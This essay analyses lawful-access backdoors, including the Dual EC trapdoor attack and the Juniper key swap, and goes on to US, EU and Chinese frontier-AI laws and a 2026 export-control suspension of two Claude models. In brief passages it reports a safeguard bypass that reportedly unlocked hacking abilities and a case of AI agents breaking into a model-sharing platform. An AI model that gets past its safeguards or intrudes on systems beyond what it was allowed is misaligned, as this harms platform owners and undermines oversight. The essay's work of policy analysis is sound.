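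Ericsson, the Swedish company that made Vodafone's switches, supplied its wiretap system in two parts. Software inside the switch copied a call and sent the copy to another phone line. A separate program let operators enter warrants and recorded them, so an auditor could compare the active taps with the warrants. Vodafone had not bought the wiretap option, but a routine upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying software anyway.

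The intruders altered 29 blocks of code in the switches so that they could start taps directly and send the copied calls to their own phones. They also changed the command that lists active programs to hide their own. In January 2005 they installed an update that accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving, and Ericsson found the rogue code while investigating the fault. Vodafone removed the code within days, which probably warned the intruders. It later lost records that might have identified them. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former American embassy official, but no court has established who was responsible.

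Vodafone had acquired an interception function it had not ordered, and its switches copied calls for whoever gave the right instructions. Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, who later helped write *Keys under doormats*, concluded that such functions invite abuse. Bellovin also stressed logging and procedure, and Spinellis points out in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that both were badly lacking in this case. Better logs would have helped the investigation. But the missing audit program might not have exposed the taps, because the intruders kept the tapped numbers in a hidden part of the switch's memory instead of the official list.

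The built-in function also may not have been essential to the crime. People who could rewrite a switch's software so thoroughly might have managed to copy calls without it, though the function may have saved them a lot of work.

An intruder can also be an employee. Barriers against outsiders would not have stopped the insiders at Telecom Italia who appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, apparently for money.

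### What Salt Typhoon reached

American authorities have confirmed less about Salt Typhoon's break-ins, which came to light in 2024, than many accounts suggest. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said hackers linked to China had broken into several telecoms companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and obtained the private communications of a few people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The agencies did not explain how the hackers got this information, and did not say the hackers had started any wiretaps themselves.

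Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) went further, reporting that the hackers reached at least nine carriers and the systems those carriers use to handle legal requests. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the Congressional Research Service wrote only that the hackers may have entered such a system. In August 2025 the FBI said the hacks had affected about 200 American organisations and about 80 countries.

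The Chinese telecom espionage case is weaker evidence against lawful access than it first appears. A senior FBI official described the wiretap systems as just one of several targets, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The call records alone would have been worth stealing, and carriers keep those for billing whether or not the law requires them to support wiretaps.

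Lawful access did add a separate danger, because Chinese intelligence could use a list of the people under court-ordered surveillance to learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered. Chinese hackers had already broken into a Google database of surveillance targets, presumably for that purpose.

The Federal Communications Commission responded in January 2025 by ruling that CALEA itself requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, urged the Commission to keep the ruling, as did Public Knowledge and the R Street Institute. But that November, under a new chairman who considered the ruling unlawful and ineffective, the Commission rescinded it and chose to rely on carriers' voluntary improvements. American carriers' duty to make wiretaps possible therefore remains more detailed than any duty to protect the equipment used for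 them.

### A formula with a secret key

Mathematics seems to offer a way to build access that only one party can use. The NSA calls this NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA designed, looks very much like an attempt to build such access.

Encryption needs random numbers that nobody can guess. A computer usually gathers a little real randomness and puts it into a generator, a formula that produces a long series of numbers from it. The generator keeps a hidden number called its state. At each step it produces an output and a new state, and anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output.

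Dual EC does this with points on an elliptic curve. There is a rule for adding two such points to get a third, so one can also multiply a point by a whole number by adding it to itself repeatedly. Multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards and recover s from P and sP when the numbers are large. The standard fixed two points, P and Q. A generator in state s does the following:

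- It outputs the x-coordinate (the horizontal position) of the point sQ, leaving out the first 16 bits.
- It takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next state.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points made sure that P = dQ and kept the number d. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain the attack. The attacker sees one output and tries the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. For each, the equation of the curve gives the rest of the point, so one of the candidates is sQ. The attacker multiplies it by d:

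d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so the attacker can predict everything that follows. The same relationship holds with ordinary numbers. If Q is 5 and d is 3, then P is 15. If the hidden state s is 7, the output is 35, and multiplying it by 3 gives 105, which is also 7 times 15, or sP. Here anyone could find s by dividing 35 by 5. On the curve nobody can do that division, so only the holder of d can get sP from the output.

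A web server sends some random numbers openly at the start of a connection and uses others as secret keys, so an eavesdropper may see enough to start working out the keys. Bernstein and other researchers tested this by replacing the standard's points with their own, for which they knew d. Using a small research cluster, they broke a connection in under three seconds when it used one version of a library by the security company RSA, and in about an hour when it used another version.

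No outsider has seen d, the secret number for the standard's points, but there is strong circumstantial evidence that the NSA had it. The NSA supplied the points. In a 2004 email, Don Johnson, an industry cryptographer working on the standard, explained that Q could have been generated by a different procedure, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he could not discuss it publicly. That procedure would have made it much harder for the designers to know d. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible back door at a conference in 2007. NIST, the federal standards agency, kept Dual EC anyway, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. It withdrew its recommendation only after 2013 press reports on Snowden's documents indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness.

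By then many products contained Dual EC, although it was far slower than the alternatives. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported from two sources that RSA had received $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default in a widely used toolkit. The payment was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue for the previous year. In a statement that Princeton's CITP quotes, RSA later denied having made a secret contract to include a generator that it knew to be flawed. The denial does not rule out that RSA took the money without knowing about the flaw, and several employees told Menn that officials had misled the company. If so, the government co-opted a firm that did not know its product was flawed.

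### Changing the lock at Juniper

Juniper Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) cites a former intelligence official and three employees who said that the Pentagon had insisted on Dual EC and tied some future contracts to its use. Juniper used its own value of Q and claimed to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that the second generator never ran because of a programming error.

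In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with a different one. Official releases contained the new Q until December 2015, and whoever chose it could presumably decrypt traffic through the firewalls. Checkoway and colleagues showed that this was feasible by installing their own Q on a firewall and decrypting its connections. Juniper blamed a sophisticated state hacking unit. Bloomberg identified the hackers as APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to attribution without conclusive evidence.

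Dual EC is the best available test of the second premise, because its formula really does favour one party, the holder of the secret number d. But the intruders did not need to steal d, because they could change Q and so decide whose secret number would work. The new output looked as random as the old, so no test of it could reveal the change. A government would therefore have to protect every copy of the software that contains Q, as well as keeping d secret.

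People who can edit a company's source code could plant a weakness of their own, but Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding secret access to a program that has none usually takes far more conspicuous changes than altering access that already exists. That is probably true of access for secretly decrypting traffic. However, someone also added a master password to Juniper's code, and that small change went unnoticed for more than two years.

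### Adding a silent participant

*Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, a 2018 article by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two technical directors at GCHQ, proposed a design that avoids a master key. Under this design, a provider could answer a warrant by "silently adding a law enforcement participant to a group chat or call". Heron's server determines whose keys each phone uses to encrypt a message. Heron would add a police device to a suspect's chat, and the other phones would encrypt a copy of each message for it without showing the users that anyone had joined.

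This is an argument against the first premise. The provider already manages the list of participants in each conversation, so the police would be using a power the provider already has, and Levy and Robinson wrote that "you don't even have to touch the encryption". They were partly right, because a thief could not steal one key and read years of old messages, and each use would affect only the chosen conversation.

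But hiding the extra participant does require a new capability, though Levy and Robinson made it smaller and safer than escrow. Technology companies, academics and civil-liberties groups objected in the *Coalition Letter to GCHQ on Ghost Proposal* (2019) that the design would undermine how users check whom they are talking to. Heron would have to give its users an app that could conceal a participant, and an intruder who controlled its servers could then do the same. Since 2018, WhatsApp and Apple have also introduced checks that help a phone detect an unexpected key, so a provider would now have to weaken those too.

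### Systems with no known breach

Carriers in many countries have run interception systems for decades, and the public knows of only a few serious abuses. Abelson and colleagues themselves call the number of cases "small but troubling". This record is evidence against the third premise, at least if the premise means that intruders will find every such capability.

Breaches are hard to count because successful intruders hide. Vodafone learned of its taps because text messages went undelivered, and Juniper shipped the altered Q for three years. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 carriers run interception systems for 20 years and the public learns of five breaches. Each carrier would seem to have about a 1 percent chance of a breach over that period. If nine in ten breaches stay secret, there were 50, and the chance is about 10 percent. The NSA's tests of telephone switches also suggest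 that weaknesses are much more common than known breaches.

So the record supports a weaker premise, that intruders will find some of these capabilities and nobody can tell in advance which. That is reason enough for concern at a company with a billion users, because one breach could expose all of them, but it is a weaker objection to a small system that a competent operator watches closely. Extending access to messaging apps would also involve hundreds of thousands of developers, many with far fewer resources than a telephone company.

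### The cost of unsolved crimes

Scholars Strategy Network's *How to Think about Access by Law Enforcement to Encrypted Electronic Data* disputes the fourth premise, arguing that some unresolvable security risks may be acceptable because trade-offs are inevitable. For example, a system with some risk may be worth having if it helps to catch murderers. Security researchers can estimate how likely a breach is, but they have no special authority on how many thefts of private messages would be worth one solved murder.

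The reply shows that the fourth premise is unproven, but not that it is false. Nobody has a reliable count of the crimes that go unsolved because of encryption. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had badly overcounted the phones it could not unlock, and a locked phone does not always mean an unsolved case. Some suspects would also move to foreign apps without built-in access, and police can sometimes hack a suspect's device instead. Both reduce the benefit of a mandate, though it would still help police catch careless criminals.

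The balance also depends on the design. A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, rejected both the view that attempts at access should stop and the view that the police need access to everything to protect the public. Its *Encryption Policy Key Takeaways* concludes that no single approach will suit every technology, and sets out principles for judging proposals about mobile phones. Phones seem the right place to look for an exception. If a design opened only phones that the police physically held, a foreign intelligence service could not use it to read millions of people's messages from abroad. The maker would still have to guard the unlocking key for years and verify requests from thousands of police forces. Those are serious problems, but a failure would expose the owners of lost, stolen or seized phones, while the theft of a messaging service's escrow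 key could expose all its users.

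## Laws on how technology is built and sold

CALEA binds every American telephone carrier, including those that have never received a wiretap order. It is a general statute, in which the legislature defines a class of firms and gives them all the same duties in advance. Judge Pym's order to Apple, by contrast, concerned one company and one phone.

A company can read a general statute before it designs a product, and its rivals bear the same costs. Officials also can't easily use such a law to punish a firm that annoyed them, because it applies to everyone else too. An order to a single firm can fit the facts far better, but an official chooses who receives it, and other firms may never learn what it required.

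The control a general statute gives the state depends on which firms it covers, what they must do, what information the state receives, and the penalties for a breach. A weakness in any of these can make the others ineffective. A billion-dollar fine does not deter firms if officials cannot detect breaches, and a strict duty does not bind a company that falls just outside the statute's definition of covered firms.

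### Current AI laws compared

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three follow "the same core regulatory template", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The details below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the statute; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's bill text, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

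| | Who is covered | Main duties | What the state learns | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data; above the threshold, also testing, risk reduction and security | That a model has reached the threshold, within two weeks; serious incidents; documentation on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
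| California SB 53 | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | A report with each new model; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | Incidents within 15 days; from large developers, regular summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries; major owners | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
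| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries; a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| China's filing and labelling rules | Public AI services that could sway opinion or mobilise people; labelling also binds platforms | Security assessment and filing; visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content | Test results and details of the algorithm | Depends on the underlying law; regulators can also suspend the service |

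The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The American laws require a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but they set no level of safety that a model must reach. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The developer decides how much of this risk is tolerable, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. By Weber's test, California controls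 what developers disclose, but the developers still decide what to release.

Chinese regulators have more control over the product. Before a chatbot or other covered service launches, its provider must assess it and the authorities also test it. A national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of them. Regulators can delay a chatbot if they dislike its answers on politics, so the provider's filing with them works much like a licence application.

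New York and Illinois bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a developer that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

### A developer below the American threshold

Tern, a hypothetical developer, earned $600 million last year and sells access to its models in the United States and the EU. Its largest model took 3 x 10^25 operations to train. Tern's revenue exceeds the $500 million threshold, but none of the three state laws applies because the model used less than a third of the computing power needed to trigger them. Tern could release the model without publishing a safety framework or reporting an accident to any state.

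The EU Act applies, and Tern's model is above the European threshold for extra duties. Tern must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. It must also prepare the documentation, publish the summary of its training data, test the model for serious risks and protect the weights. The Act requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The maximum fine is 3% of Tern's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of its turnover is $18 million, so the two amounts are close at recent exchange rates. If Tern offered the model to the public in China, it would have to go through the filing process there first.

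Now suppose Tern uses another 8 x 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. These operations count under the state laws, so the total of 1.1 x 10^26 makes Tern a large frontier developer. It must publish a report by the time it releases the model and send California a summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. From January it must also file statements in New York and Illinois. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California and 72 hours to report one to each of the other two states. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to warn a suitable authority.

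If Tern failed to report one incident to all three states, it could owe $1 million to each, or half a percent of its revenue. A second failure could cost it $7 million. The European maximum is several times the fine for a first failure and, unlike the American fines, rises as the company grows.

If Tern earned $400 million, it would be a smaller developer. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic information about its model, but the main penalty clauses in all three states mention only large developers, so these duties would carry no fine of their own.

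### When the threshold misses the frontier

Legislators treated the use of 10^26 operations in training as a sign that a model was at the frontier, as Biden's 2023 order had done. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many recent gains came from better algorithms rather than more computing power.

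This does not free Anthropic from the statutes, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold to be covered, and a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, points out that the company's largest models may well exceed it. But the framework, the release reports and the incident reports concern only models above the threshold. For other models, California encourages developers to report incidents but does not require it. A developer that trained all its models efficiently enough to keep them below the threshold could stay at the frontier without being covered by any of the three laws.

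Before SB 53 passed, policy researcher Dean Ball noted in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that thresholds written for ordinary training had missed models that gained their abilities through reinforcement learning. SB 53 fixed this by counting later training, but efficiency gains still weaken the threshold. Ball estimated these gains at about 400 percent a year. At that rate, a model that needed 2 x 10^26 operations could be matched a year later by one that needed 4 x 10^25, which would fall below the threshold.

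Ball also had the opposite worry, that a fixed threshold would eventually catch small firms whose models were no longer close to the frontier. The revenue test largely prevents this, but a start-up with billions from investors and no sales yet would avoid the heavier duties.

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10^25 operations for large developers, which would cover Tern. McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the higher threshold alone. A lower threshold might not have been enough, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one involving death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A break-in that injured nobody and did far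 less than a billion dollars of damage would count only if it involved such deception outside a test designed to provoke it.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether a firm can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would still have to pass any change. The EU can move faster, because the Commission may designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. This brings back some of the danger of orders to single firms, since an official picks the model, though the Act lists criteria for the choice.

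Direct measures of a model's ability are hard to write into a statute, though they seem better than counts of operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that developers use it to set common limits for themselves. Loss would reflect improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of their coding and scientific problem-solving, and a developer knows the exact loss only after paying for pretraining.

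Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, and the rules would cover its research practices and the models it uses only internally. This approach seems better for duties such as security and whistleblower protection, which concern how a company works. But a legislature would still need a test for which companies are at the frontier, and computing power would probably be part of it.

### Who checks the developer

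Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Until Anthropic's disclosure, outsiders could not be sure which Claude models SB 53 covered. The published documents are also hard to check, because developers may redact them to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

A voluntary assessment in autumn 2026 gives an idea of how much evidence can be withheld from readers. Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping competitors,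 and it let METR disclose that evidence was missing, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

Illinois has the best auditing law so far. It is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but cannot have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to a State Assembly analysis. The final law does not require audits.

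The Illinois scheme has its own weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who has a reason to be lenient to get hired again the next year. The bill guarantees state officials only a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

Whistleblowers can fill some of the gap. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who manage critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Other employees must rely on California's older, more general whistleblower protections.

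### Whether large firms wrote the rules

In SB 53, which Anthropic supported, California's legislators acknowledged that the major AI developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks. Critics of regulation often warn that large firms will capture it by shaping rules that suit them and burden their rivals. SB 53 is open to that suspicion because it requires what the leading developers were already doing.

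The burden on rivals is fairly light here, since small developers are exempt from the heaviest duties and the fines. A stronger complaint is that the law requires too little of large developers. It does discourage them from quietly abandoning their promises. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and until then the state can fine it for breaking the old one. But a developer can still weaken its framework whenever it is willing to explain the change publicly, and the risk of fines gives it a reason to promise little in the first place.

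Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents disclosure as a first step that builds evidence for later regulation. That is a good defence of disclosure if the regulation follows. Lawmakers would need to use the incident reports to write specific duties, and by then developers will know far more about the evidence than lawmakers do.

Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and proposes that competing private bodies certify developers under government authorisation and oversight. Developers that opted in would be protected from some lawsuits over what their customers do with a model. Competition might produce better tests, but a developer would have good reason to prefer the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but their success would depend on whether the government actually withdrew a lenient certifier's authority. Anthropic's support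 for a lower threshold is some evidence against simple regulatory capture, since McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. It never became law, according to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

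An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The federal government can sue states or attach conditions to their funding, but overriding state laws outright takes an Act of Congress, and Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted its own law in July. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, notes the tension between these state laws and the administration's push for a single federal law.

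SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An agency could therefore free a developer from a particular state duty by writing an incompatible term into a contract, without asking Congress to act.

In his order, Trump warned of fifty discordant state laws. State laws on frontier models conflict only modestly so far, because a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. They would conflict more if other states chose different definitions. A single federal law with equally strict duties could fix that without reducing safety, so the dispute is over how much such a law would require.

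Opponents of regulation add that any delay helps China. Abiri replies that a lead gained by dropping safeguards would not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. His figures can also support the other side, because a country with a narrow lead has more reason to fear even a small delay. Abiri's better argument is that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. Laws that mostly require companies to publish documents and report accidents also seem unlikely to cause a long delay.

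### A law with one company's name in it

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which named ByteDance and TikTok and gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. If ByteDance missed the deadline, the law barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying the app and set fines of up to $5,000 for each user they helped to reach it. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory reach $850 billion. Like Hegseth's ban on Anthropic's dealings with contractors, the law worked through the companies that TikTok depended on.

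The Act also lets the president apply it to other large apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but the president must first find a significant threat to national security, give public notice and report to Congress. Congress skipped these steps for TikTok. It had held hearings, and officials had negotiated with the company for years, so the decision was not careless. But the Act would require the extra steps for a large rival app from another Chinese company, even one with the same data practices.

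TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and accepted the government's interest in keeping China from collecting data on 170 million Americans. They thought TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently, but they stressed that their ruling was narrow. An appeals court had already rejected the claim that the law was a bill of attainder, a legislative punishment without trial, because it saw the forced sale as a way to prevent harm.

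The case provides a usable test, under which a law is general if another firm in the same position would face the same duty through the same procedure. SB 53 passes even if it covers only a handful of companies, because it would also cover any other company that crossed its thresholds. The TikTok provision fails, but Congress was at least candid in naming the company, since it could have written thresholds that only TikTok met and called the result a general rule.

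Enforcement depended much more on the president than on the text of the Act. The Act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, for a sale already in progress. Trump instead told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and renewed the instruction repeatedly for a year. Apple and Google carried the app, relying on letters in which the Attorney General promised that they would not be liable. A company in that position has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the administration, which could change its mind and expose it to ruinous fines.

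The sale of TikTok's American business closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each took 15 percent of a new American joint venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the Act's limit of 20. ByteDance also kept parts of the business such as advertising and e-commerce, and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which is to retrain it on American users' data. The Act forbids any continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm, so it is at best unclear whether the deal complies. But Congress left it to the president to decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had approved this one in September 2025. The American government therefore decided who could own TikTok without taking any shares in it.

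## Government control over the release of AI models

The state laws on frontier models let developers decide when to release a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration began taking part in that decision, first through a voluntary review and then, ten days later, through an export control order that took two models off the market.

### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a review with three steps:

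1. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of its "advanced cyber capabilities". A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get early access to the model.

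The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a broader proposal, made by Amodei on 10 June, for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would also cover biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated research that could speed up the other dangers.

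The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out, although press reports described them as a wait before public release. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March, its partners can have it on 31 March, but the order sets no date for release to anyone else. It also gives no criteria for choosing partners. A May draft would have allowed the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

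The NSA might want to use the models it reviews, since it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. The order requires the government's access to come with limits on use and disclosure, but does not require that access to end after 30 days. On 5 June Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. NIST, a civilian agency, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their new models, but the order gives it only a consulting role.

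Section 3(c) of the order disclaims mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer covers only "this section". Another clause preserves every power agencies hold under other laws, and a third denies developers any right to enforce the order in court. A developer could not sue under the order if officials kept a model for 60 days, or if an agency blocked its release under an older statute.

### The Fable and Mythos directive

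Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for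 everyone, including Americans.

The letter followed a warning from another company, which had found a way around the safeguards. Citing press reports, Rozenshtein (2026) identifies the company in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass gave users something like a working cyber weapon. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

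Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account. The company had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses, and argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked for the restrictions to be lifted.

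Anthropic described what the demonstration had produced, while officials may have worried about what a skilled attacker could do with the same method. The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether the government's fears were justified. Anthropic's comparison with other models seems more useful because security researchers could test it. If the comparison was correct, the government had little reason to restrict Fable alone. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Hegseth, who was still fighting Anthropic over its designation as a supply-chain risk, publicly celebrated the directive. That is a reason to suspect the government's motive, though Fable could have been dangerous even if officials disliked Anthropic.

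Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June by letting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos. On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he did so in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, address them and cooperate with the government. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure it had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*. "Alignment" could mean that a safeguard had been repaired, or something much broader.

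### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used one to control access to an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export control bureau, later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

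Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows a licence requirement when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

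Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the second provision concerns particular countries, and the letter covered foreigners from every country. Anthropic needed a licence even to let a Canadian accountant living in Ohio use Fable, unless she was a permanent resident.

Commerce also had to treat using a model as an export, although Fable's users never receive its weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

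Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might answer. The department could argue that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. But the regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. A company may give a foreigner in the United States object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the controlled source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably should not make sharing a model's answers one.

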